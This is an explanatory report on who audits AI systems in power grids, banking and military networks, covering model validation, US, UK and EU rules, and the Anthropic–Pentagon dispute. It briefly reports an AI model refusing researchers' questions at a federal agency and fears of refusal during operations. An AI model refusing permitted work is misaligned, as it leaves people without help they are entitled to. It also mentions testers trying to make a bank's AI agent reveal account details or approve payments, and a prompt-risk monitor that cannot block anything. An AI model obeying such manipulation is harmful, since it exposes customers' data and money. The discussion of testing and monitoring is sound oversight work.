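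| 3. Behaviour | The vendor's test reports or EU technical documentation | Tests plans on a replica, with extra cases for solar parks and storms | No plan that reaches the screen overloads a line, including in the N-1 case |
| 4. People | Training records and shift logs | Watches shifts and mixes wrong plans into simulator sessions | Engineers do at least as well with the tool as without it, and can work a full shift after it fails |
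| 5. Duration | Vendor contract and incident reports | Checks the duty to give notice of faults, the list of changes that trigger new tests, and how long the company keeps its logs | The company keeps complete logs and old model versions until the next audit |

The auditor first checks whether the AI tool can control grid equipment, because this takes fairly little work and the result could change the rest of the audit. If the auditor finds an open route to a breaker, the company must either close it or accept a much stricter audit, since the tool can act by itself. The auditor then confirms which version of the tool is in use before testing its behaviour, so that nobody spends weeks testing the wrong one.

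The third step depends most on the vendor. If the vendor refuses to provide its test reports, the auditor should record that refusal next to the result.

The report should give a separate finding for each of the five requirements. A single overall pass could hide that the auditor checked the tool's permissions thoroughly but watched only two night shifts. The regional body's auditors could use the first two findings as evidence in a CIP audit. They would have no NERC requirement for judging most of the third and fourth, so the company would have to decide what level of performance to accept.

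## How are AI systems in finance checked?

NERC's standards don't specify how good the switching tool's advice has to be. Banks have an established method for that kind of question, called model validation, in which people who didn't build a model check its design, data and results. These validators usually work for the bank. Regulators mostly check that the bank has validated the model properly, and less often test the model themselves.

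### What a validator does

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model that estimates each loan applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. The validator first examines its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits the purpose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), this includes the method, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. In a simple formula, the validator can check that more debt raises the predicted risk. Such checks reveal less when hundreds of inputs interact, so the validator might compare the model with a simpler one that uses ten inputs. If the complicated model predicts defaults hardly any better, the bank is taking on extra risk for little benefit.

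The validator also compares a sample of loan records with the original documents and looks for gaps. Some faults are harder to see. An input that the bank recorded only after a borrower missed a payment would make the model look excellent in tests but would be useless for new applicants. The bank also has outcomes only for the loans it made. If it used to reject everyone with a short credit history, its data contains almost no information about how such people repay.

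The validator then carries out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Before the model enters service, the validator tests it on past loans that its developers didn't use, preferably from a later period. Once the model is in use, defaults take months to appear, so ongoing monitoring includes earlier signs of trouble, such as missed first payments, a change in the mix of applicants, or loan officers overriding the model more often.

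These checks are of little use if the head of lending can ignore the results. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Larger banks usually add internal auditors, who check that the validators are doing their job but generally don't repeat the validation.

### Is a 3 per cent default rate just bad luck?

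The model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 loans, or 200, will default in their first year, but 300 do. To judge whether this could be chance, the validator first assumes that the model is right and that borrowers default independently of one another. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the expected number, is then √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. The number of defaults would fall between 173 and 227 in about 95 per cent of years. A total of 300 is about seven standard deviations above the prediction, and the chance of that many or more would be less than one in a billion.

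However, borrowers don't default independently, because a recession or a rise in interest rates hurts many of them at once. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows by a factor of 1 + 9,999ρ. A correlation of only 0.005 makes that factor about 51, which raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 100. A total of 300 is then one standard deviation above the prediction. A bank might see a year that bad about once every seven years, so the total alone isn't enough to tell a poor model from a bad year.

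The validator can learn more by dividing the loans into groups. Suppose branches made half the loans and outside brokers arranged the other half, and the model predicted 100 defaults in each group. If the branch loans had 105 defaults and the broker loans had 195, a recession would be an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected both groups. The validator would look for a fault specific to the broker loans, such as brokers overstating applicants' incomes. If each group had 150 defaults, the model might still be ranking borrowers correctly, in which case the bank could raise all its estimates by half instead of replacing the model.

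Before seeing the results, the bank should decide how large an error requires action. The threshold depends partly on the money at stake. A hundred extra defaults on $10,000 loans, with 60 per cent of each loan lost, would cost $600,000. The same error on large mortgages could cost many times more.

### The US guidance of April 2026

American bank regulators first issued joint guidance on model risk in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The OCC published the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, finds that the new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but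 describes them in far less detail. Davis Polk, another law firm, writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | Enough independence to stay objective; the quality of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
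| What counts as a model | Includes methods based on mathematical theories | Only complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Bank doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The exclusion doesn't apply to other kinds of AI, so the guidance still covers the bank's machine-learning credit model. If the bank instead used a large language model to read applications and recommend decisions, the guidance would not apply, although that system would be harder to validate. Regulators can still act if poor management of any model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

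In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said that the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 13 November, doesn't include one, so the request had apparently not been issued seven months later. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a separate FDIC request that mentions agentic AI but is about IT examinations.

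The OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI on 4 November. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies have adopted for what they previously called AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says that examiners may judge an AI system more by the consequences of its actions than by its sophistication. A simple agent that can make payments could therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework has four risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second highest.

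In the framework, the OCC also says that validating a system once may not be enough when its answers vary or a vendor can alter the model, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, a bank that claims to use no AI may still have to show its software and vendor inventories, because a vendor could have added AI in a routine update.

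### Is the lighter approach a mistake?

Banks had complained that the old guidance made it too hard to adopt AI. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said it predated generative AI, created uncertainty and hurt banks' ability to innovate (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). His association represents the banks that would save money from the change, but critics of the change accept part of the argument. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that the 2011 guidance suited traditional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models slowed careful adoption.

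The approach also lets banks focus their effort where a mistake would do the most harm. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. A small bank gains little from fully revalidating a stable model every year if the model affects only a few loans. The OCC had already said in October 2025 that it would stop criticising banks solely for how often or how widely they validated models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

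The American Banker article's main objection is that the agencies removed a framework for generative and agentic AI without replacing it. According to the article, banks relied on flawed risk models before the 2008 financial crisis, with too little independent challenge. The OCC's November framework only partly addresses the objection, because it is voluntary and covers only the banks the OCC supervises.

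The $30 billion threshold also fails to account for small banks that use the same model. If two hundred of them bought one vendor's credit model, each could reasonably treat it as a minor risk, yet a single fault would affect all of them at once. The guidance covers risks that several models share within one bank, but not the risk from one model used by many banks. A joint validation, like the shared audit of the switching tool's model, would reduce this risk.

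How well these checks work depends largely on whether examiners can act before a weak model causes losses. In 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to define unsafe or unsound practices mainly by material financial harm, and the OCC issued a final rule on the subject in August 2026. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to withdraw policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, saying the changes would leave banks more exposed to cyber threats.

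Bank examiners still ask about AI. *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, describes routine examinations in which examiners asked banks to map their use of AI in lending and show whether they could shut systems down. These questions are useful, but a bank can answer them without proving that its model works.

Fewer checks on minor models are reasonable. The reduced emphasis on validators' independence is harder to defend, because independence makes an internal review more credible and matters most when the results are bad for business. A bank can save money by validating less often and still keep the developers' manager from controlling the validators' pay.

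### Britain's model risk principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, put five model risk principles into effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and grading models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and safeguards for models with known weaknesses. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its overall system for managing model risk. Banks assess themselves against the principles and plan how to fix any gaps.

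Unlike the American agencies, the PRA makes independent validation a separate principle. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it could cover the language model that recommends loan decisions. But the principles are expectations rather than detailed rules, and they apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, the financial cushion a bank needs to absorb losses.

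In both Britain and the EU, a bank must get its supervisor's approval before it uses an internal model to calculate how much capital it must hold. A model that underestimates losses could benefit the bank by lowering that amount. The supervisor's specialists can examine the model, its data and its past errors, and can make the bank hold more capital if they find weaknesses. Supervisors don't routinely examine other models this closely, including many that decide who gets a loan.

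The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority can also order a review by a "skilled person", usually an accounting or consulting firm, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator sets the questions and can appoint the reviewer itself, but the bank pays.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers the security and reliability of their technology, including AI, but not whether a credit model predicts defaults well. The EU AI Act separately covers credit scoring of individuals and relies on the provider's own assessment.

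DORA requires the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists attack a firm's systems the way real criminals or hostile states might. Firms that authorities select must do this at least every three years. A test goes roughly as follows:

1. A small team at the bank chooses which critical services to test, and the authority approves the scope.
2. Threat-intelligence specialists study who might attack the bank and how, and write realistic scenarios.
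3. Testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend those systems don't know about the test.
4. Testers and defenders go through the attacks together, and the bank plans its repairs.
5. The authority confirms in writing that the test met the requirements.

The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions but must hire outsiders for every third test. If a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers, testers could try to make the agent reveal account details or approve a payment. Testers attack live systems, so the result doesn't depend on how closely a replica matches them. As with other adversarial tests, though, the authority's written confirmation doesn't mean the bank is secure.

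DORA also addresses the access problem that an auditor of the switching tool would face. If a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and the authorities unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must cooperate, though the parties can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers. These rights clearly cover security and service records, but a supplier could dispute whether they cover a model's parameters or training data, so the bank should name both in the contract.

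American banks have to negotiate these rights without such a requirement. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists audit rights among the extra contract terms that banks might seek from AI vendors. US agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers in September 2026, but The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that this guidance would not be enforceable either.

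Even a large bank has little power over a cloud company that serves thousands of other customers. DORA therefore lets European authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models. Each supplier has a lead authority, which can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that obstructs it up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months.

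The authority can't fine a supplier just for rejecting its recommendations. It can publicise the refusal, and national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. That would be drastic if the banks had no other supplier to turn to. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI.

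### Controls on automated trading

A failing trading algorithm can lose money in minutes, while a failing credit model may take months, so regulators in the US and Europe rely heavily on automatic limits. The US market access rule, which the SEC enforced against Knight Capital, requires brokers to stop orders from reaching the market if they exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them. A separate rule requires exchanges and other major market systems to have a yearly review by objective, qualified people, who may be employees.

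EU rules for investment firms are more detailed. A firm must test each algorithm away from the live market and introduce it under preset limits. It must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and a monitoring system that raises alerts within five seconds of a problem. Every year, the firm must validate its algorithms and controls, and test its systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The risk management staff write the validation report, internal auditors examine it and senior managers approve it. Regulators can ask for the report and demand a description of the firm's strategies.

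Price and order limits work like the monitor on the switching tool. A limit on how often a strategy can repeat itself might have stopped Knight's old code within seconds. These controls are less effective against an algorithm that learns to mislead other traders through thousands of small orders, each within the limits. The firm or the exchange has to study the pattern of trading to detect this behaviour.

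In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed that trading firms keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak would expose their most valuable secrets, and the commission withdrew the plan in 2020. Inspectors would learn little about a machine-learning trading model from its source code without also having its parameters and the data it receives.

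### Which of these are third-party checks?

The table uses "third party" in the looser sense that includes regulators. It also includes the yearly audit of a bank's accounts, in which an outside accounting firm must gather evidence about expected loan losses and may test the models used to estimate them.

| Check | Who does the work | Is it a third-party check? |
|---|---|---|
| Model validation | Bank staff, or consultants they direct | No. Supervisors may read the results |
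| Routine bank examination | Supervisor | Yes, but mostly of the bank's procedures |
| Approval of capital models | Supervisor | Yes, of the model itself |
| Audit of the accounts | Outside accounting firm | Yes, but only of models that affect the accounts |
| Skilled person review | Outside firm that answers the regulator's questions | Yes |
| Threat-led penetration test | Outside testers or bank staff, under an authority | Yes with outside testers, but only of security |
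| Audit under a supplier contract | The bank or a firm acting for it | No. A customer is checking its supplier |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | European authorities | Yes, of the supplier's technology risks |
| Yearly validation of trading algorithms | The trading firm's own staff | No. Regulators may read the report |

A credit model that only decides who gets a loan could go through most of these checks without any outsider testing its predictions. Its validators work for the bank, examiners mainly read the validators' written work, and penetration testers look for security weaknesses. In Britain, a regulator with doubts about such a model could order a skilled person to repeat the comparison of predicted and actual defaults using the bank's loan records.

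## Who checks AI systems in military networks?

The people who check military AI mostly work for the state that runs it, so their independence depends on which part of the state employs them, what they are allowed to see and who reads their reports. Nobody outside government has a power over military AI comparable to that of British financial regulators, who can order an outside firm to test a bank's model.

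### Why outside auditors are rare

An outside auditor needs permission to see classified material, and the organisation under audit often controls that permission. In the United States, a firm can't apply for a security clearance on its own, so a government agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it for work that requires access. The firm's staff then need personal clearances, a specific reason to see each kind of material, and a secure room to read it in. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

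An audit's findings are sensitive too. If an auditor reports that an image-recognition model misses tanks under a certain kind of netting, the army can fix the model, but an enemy who reads the report learns how to hide tanks. Armed forces therefore restrict test results, and an auditor can rarely publish enough for others to check the audit.

These are good reasons to limit who carries out an audit, but they don't justify leaving it to the developer or to the commanders who want the system. Many states therefore assign audits to separate offices inside government.

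### What independence means inside a state

The table lists the main American bodies that check these systems. An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and failures inside a department, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the whole federal government for Congress.

| Checker | What it may see | To whom it reports | Main limit on its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Any Pentagon record the Director considers necessary | Secretary of Defense and Congress | The Secretary can cut the office's staff |
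| Test agencies of the armed services | Data from the tests they run | Leaders of their own service | The service usually wants the weapon |
| Pentagon inspector general | Most records, but the Secretary can block some audits on national security grounds | Secretary of Defense and Congress | The President can dismiss the inspector general |
| GAO | Agency records, including classified ones, with more difficulty over intelligence | Congress | It can recommend changes but not order them |
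| Cleared contractors | Whatever their contract and clearances cover | The office that hired them | That office can end the contract |
| Legal reviewers of weapons | The design, intended use and test results that the weapon's developers supply | Senior military or Pentagon lawyers | They depend on other people's tests |

The Director's office neither builds nor uses weapons, so it could count as a third party in the looser sense that includes regulators. But the Secretary of Defense is in charge of both the office and the forces that want the weapon. The Pentagon inspector general's independence is similarly limited. President Trump dismissed the one in office in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general from other departments.

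GAO is further from the chain of command. Its staff worked with Pentagon officials to choose cases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI, so an outsider would struggle even to list the systems to audit. But GAO mostly examines how agencies buy and manage systems, and seldom tests a model itself.

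### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that included the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. For a major weapon, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The Director approves the plan for the operational test before it begins.
2. A test agency from the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps runs the test with ordinary troops. The manufacturer's employees generally can't take part unless they would also support the weapon in combat.
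3. The Director's staff observe the test and analyse the data.
4. The Director tells the Secretary and Congress whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions. The weapon can't go into full production before this report.

The Secretary can still buy the weapon after a negative report, but Congress can then ask why. The process suits tanks better than AI models because a vendor may replace a model several times a year without a new production decision. The Pentagon therefore has to find another point at which to require a test.

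In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work that the law didn't require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list in 2025. Action officers, who assess the programmes' tests, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

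Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30, and lost expertise in fields such as electronic warfare. A letter from members of Congress, dated 12 August and published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites further figures from GAO and says that the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense instead gives 173 as the number before the office removed 90. The letter's version seems more likely, because 265 less about 90 is close to 173. On those figures, programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. This is only a rough guide, since the posts include administrators and leave out military staff.

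The cuts also reduced the remaining staff's access to information. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed the office's test data under contract. When the Pentagon stopped work on that contract, action officers had trouble getting the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure workspace they needed for classified programmes. An action officer may therefore have a legal right to every record but lack the database access or secure room needed to read it.

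GAO also reports that action officers feared the armed services could use "middle tier" programmes, a faster route for developing and fielding new equipment, to avoid some operational tests. The congressional letter says that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. In its covering letter, GAO asked whether explicit requirements were needed to ensure that the office oversees middle-tier and classified programmes. A service that wants new AI software quickly has a strong reason to choose the middle-tier route.

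Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Some programmes left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or a merger with another programme. The warning about undocumented faults comes largely from staff whose own office was cut, and it concerns increased risk rather than a particular defective weapon.

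Even so, the cuts are hard to defend as merely removing waste. The members of Congress wrote that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts. They also complained that by 31 July the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Without those reports, outsiders know much less about which weapons failed their tests.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

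The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

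Developers have to test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. If a system's behaviour changes, for example because it has learned from new data, the Pentagon has to test it again. The Director's office judges whether the tests of weapons on its list were good enough.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces receive them. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of purchasing for the second. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

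All these officials work for the Pentagon, so the check is internal even though several of them must sign off. Congress has added some outside scrutiny by requiring the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive and to report to them each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

The directive leaves out much of the AI that influences who gets attacked. According to GAO, the Pentagon's Maven system searches images for potential targets, which people then assess. Maven doesn't fire weapons, so the senior review would not normally apply to it. An analyst who trusts its suggestions too readily could still approve an attack on the wrong building.

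### Legal reviews of new weapons

Before a state adopts a new weapon, its lawyers may also have to decide whether using it would be legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires this of states that have joined. The United States hasn't joined, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

A lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The lawyer can answer these questions for a rifle mostly from its design, but for a drone that recognises targets with AI, the last answer depends on how often the drone confuses soldiers with civilians where the force plans to use it. The lawyer therefore needs good test data and someone who can explain it. If the developer retrains the model, the legal conclusion may no longer hold.

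Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. No international body checks these reviews, although states have discussed them in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

### Permission to run on a classified network

Before anyone can use software on a classified Pentagon network, an official has to authorise it. The usual process has five steps:

1. The system's owner decides how much harm would follow if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable.
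2. The owner chooses security measures from a standard catalogue, such as access limits, encryption and logs, and installs them.
3. Assessors check that the measures work. They may belong to the same department as the owner.
4. A senior official accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorisation to operate, often for up to three years.
5. Staff monitor the system and report significant changes.

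In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new framework that is still for cyber security but has more automation and continuous monitoring, which may reveal changes sooner.

An authorisation gives good evidence about who can reach a system and whether its data is protected, but very little about whether the system's answers are right. An image-analysis tool that mistakes one school bus in five for a missile launcher could still receive an authorisation if it encrypts its data, keeps proper logs and admits only cleared users. A vendor's security clearance has the same limit, because it concerns the company's ownership, staff and handling of secrets.

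The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and other reference results. These are second-party checks, which Anthropic doesn't run or supervise. The court relied heavily on sworn statements from Anthropic that the government hadn't rebutted, and its order doesn't include the test results.

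### Tests on data the vendor has not seen

Test results also depend on who chose the data. Suppose a vendor reports that its model correctly identified vehicles in 950 of 1,000 pictures, or 95 per cent. If 600 of those pictures were also in the training data and the model got all of them right, it was correct on only 350 of the 400 new ones, or 87.5 per cent. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model will perform in use.

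According to GAO's April report on AI purchases, the White House budget office advises agencies that evaluate a system independently to use data that the vendor can't access and that resembles the data in actual use as closely as possible. Armed forces are well placed to do this because they hold classified images that no vendor has seen. However, GAO didn't find that military programmes follow the guidance, which was written for federal agencies in general and may not bind the most sensitive defence systems.

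The data must also match the place where the system will work. Officials at the federal disaster agency expected a damage-assessment model to be less accurate in regions that its training images didn't cover, and had noticed that it confused different types of dwelling. They didn't document these problems, so colleagues who used the same contract elsewhere might not have learned of them. A military unit that moved an image model from desert to forest could have similar problems.

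The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, four of them at the Pentagon. The 13 don't represent all federal AI, but officials at every agency described difficulty testing AI. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. GAO recommended that they start, and all four agreed.

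Maven shows why the contract matters. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries, and are now putting measures of model performance into new contracts. Maven's managers also bought small trials from several vendors before committing to larger purchases.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

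GAO reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, including Anthropic. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Pentagon leaders replied that no company should be able to veto military operations. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

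On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to press reports, Anthropic's chief executive dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Because he was judging a competitor, an auditor would want to test the safeguard rather than rely on his opinion.

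The Pentagon issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both. The California court ruled on 27 August that the first designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers risks from "any person".

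Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever its developer intended. The court cited Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The California court had given the refusals little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

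The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the Pentagon's case in general terms, arguing that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on important technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is a fair reason to choose another supplier, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose whom it buys from. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic poses a particular danger, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

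The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

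### Could anyone verify limits on use?

Anthropic couldn't have checked whether the Pentagon kept to the two restrictions. The California court found that they existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company would probably learn of a breach only from the Pentagon, a contractor, the press or a whistleblower.

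A cleared auditor inside the Pentagon could do better. To check the limit on autonomous warfare, the auditor could trace whether the model's output can reach a weapon without a person's decision, as an auditor of the switching tool traces its routes to a breaker. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as a decision, including whether an approval counts when an officer approves 200 targets an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each.

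Mass surveillance is harder to detect. A request to match names against travel records looks like ordinary intelligence work, and whether it breaks the rule depends on how many people the records cover and how many of them are Americans. The auditor would need the prompts, the data behind them and the legal authority for each search. The auditor could use high risk scores to help choose which prompts to read, but should also read a random sample in case the monitor misses the worst ones.

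The inspector general or GAO could attempt this under existing powers, although the Secretary might be able to block the inspector general. Neither would report to Anthropic. An "any lawful use" clause would add no separate restriction, so they could check only whether the government had obeyed the law as its own lawyers read it.

Anthropic could instead train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. An outsider could test this more easily, but the Pentagon was worried about a model that refuses tasks.

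An audit could also address some of the Pentagon's fears about the vendor. Inspectors could look for network connections between the model and Anthropic. The California court accepted that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model and must supply a new one to replace it, so comparing hashes would reveal a substitution. Testers could then give each new version thousands of realistic military requests and count the refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control of training and the possibility of updates. Tests give weaker assurance about those risks, because they can miss rare behaviour in any vendor's model.

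### CMMC, the closest thing to a third-party audit

The Pentagon already relies on outside assessors for one purpose, its contractors' cyber security. The scheme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and it has three levels:

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
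| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years, or the contractor itself for some contracts |
| 3 | Sensitive information that attracts the most capable attackers | The same 110, plus 24 more | A Pentagon team, every three years |

For an outside assessment at level 2, the contractor chooses and pays a firm accredited by the Cyber AB, a private body that the Pentagon has authorised. The assessors read documents, interview staff and test the security measures. A contractor that scores at least 80 per cent can receive a conditional certificate if the remaining gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to close them. A senior manager must confirm every year that the company still complies, and a false statement can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit.

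The rules bar assessors from certifying a contractor they recently helped prepare. But contractors still choose their assessors, which gives assessors a reason not to seem too strict.

CMMC covers a contractor's own networks, not the models it supplies, and doesn't extend to classified information. Still, it shows that the Pentagon can make an outside certificate a condition of winning work, though doing so can take years. The Pentagon published the first version in January 2020, and its current schedule makes outside assessments a standard condition for many contracts only from November 2026. CMMC assessors had an established list of 110 security requirements, but no such list exists for the behaviour of military AI.

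### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence published its own rules for AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout British defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. They would cover a British tool like Maven, or one that plans aircraft maintenance.

JSP 936 requires each main defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams have to assess ethical and safety risks, test the system, record its limits and repeat the work as the system changes. The riskiest projects go to senior officials and sometimes to ministers. Teams should also obtain enough information from suppliers to judge a system they didn't build, which gives them a reason to settle access before signing a contract.

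JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. It doesn't require an accredited outside body to approve a system. The Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety in the armed forces, is separate from the teams that buy and use equipment but is part of the ministry. Military lawyers at a ministry research centre carry out the Article 36 reviews. The National Audit Office reports to Parliament, as GAO does to Congress, and mainly examines spending and management.

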